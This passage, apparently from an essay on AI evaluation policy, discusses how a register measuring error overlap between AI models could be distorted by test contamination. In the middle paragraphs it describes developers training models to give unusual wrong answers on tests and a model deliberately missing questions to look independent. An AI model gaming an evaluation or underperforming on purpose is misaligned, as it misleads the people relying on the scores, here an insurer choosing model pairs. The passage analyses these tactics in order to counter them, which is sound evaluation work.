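Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. This can distort measured overlap as well as accuracy. Suppose the drafting and checking models would each get 100 of 1,000 new questions wrong, with 60 of those errors in common. If both models memorized the answers to the same half of the test, they would share only about 30 errors. If the drafting model memorized the first half and the checking model the second, they would share none. The company would measure no overlap, but the two models would still both get 6% of its customers' questions wrong.

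A register could reduce this risk by keeping its questions secret. It could still publish each model's answers by question number, since people can count matching answers without reading the questions. It could release questions when it retires them, so that outside experts could check the answer key. The secrecy would be incomplete, because a closed model's developer receives every question the register sends to the model. The register would therefore need to replace questions regularly and retest the models that builders still use.

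Developers might also tune their models to look different from others, for example by training them to choose unusual wrong answers when unsure. This would lower a model's error agreement rate and CAPA scores, but not the number of questions that it and another model both get wrong. The change would help the insurance company only if the model also chose unusual wrong answers on customers' questions, not just on the test, because the two models would then disagree instead of repeating the same error.

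A less accurate model can also appear more independent. Suppose the checking model deliberately got another 100 questions wrong, all of which the drafting model had answered correctly. Its accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%, and its error consistency with the drafting model would fall from 0.56 to 0.31, even though the two models would still share the same 60 failures.

A register should therefore publish each model's accuracy and the number of questions both models get wrong, next to any overlap score. The insurance company could use those figures to narrow 1,225 possible pairs to a handful, then test those on its own questions about insurance claims.
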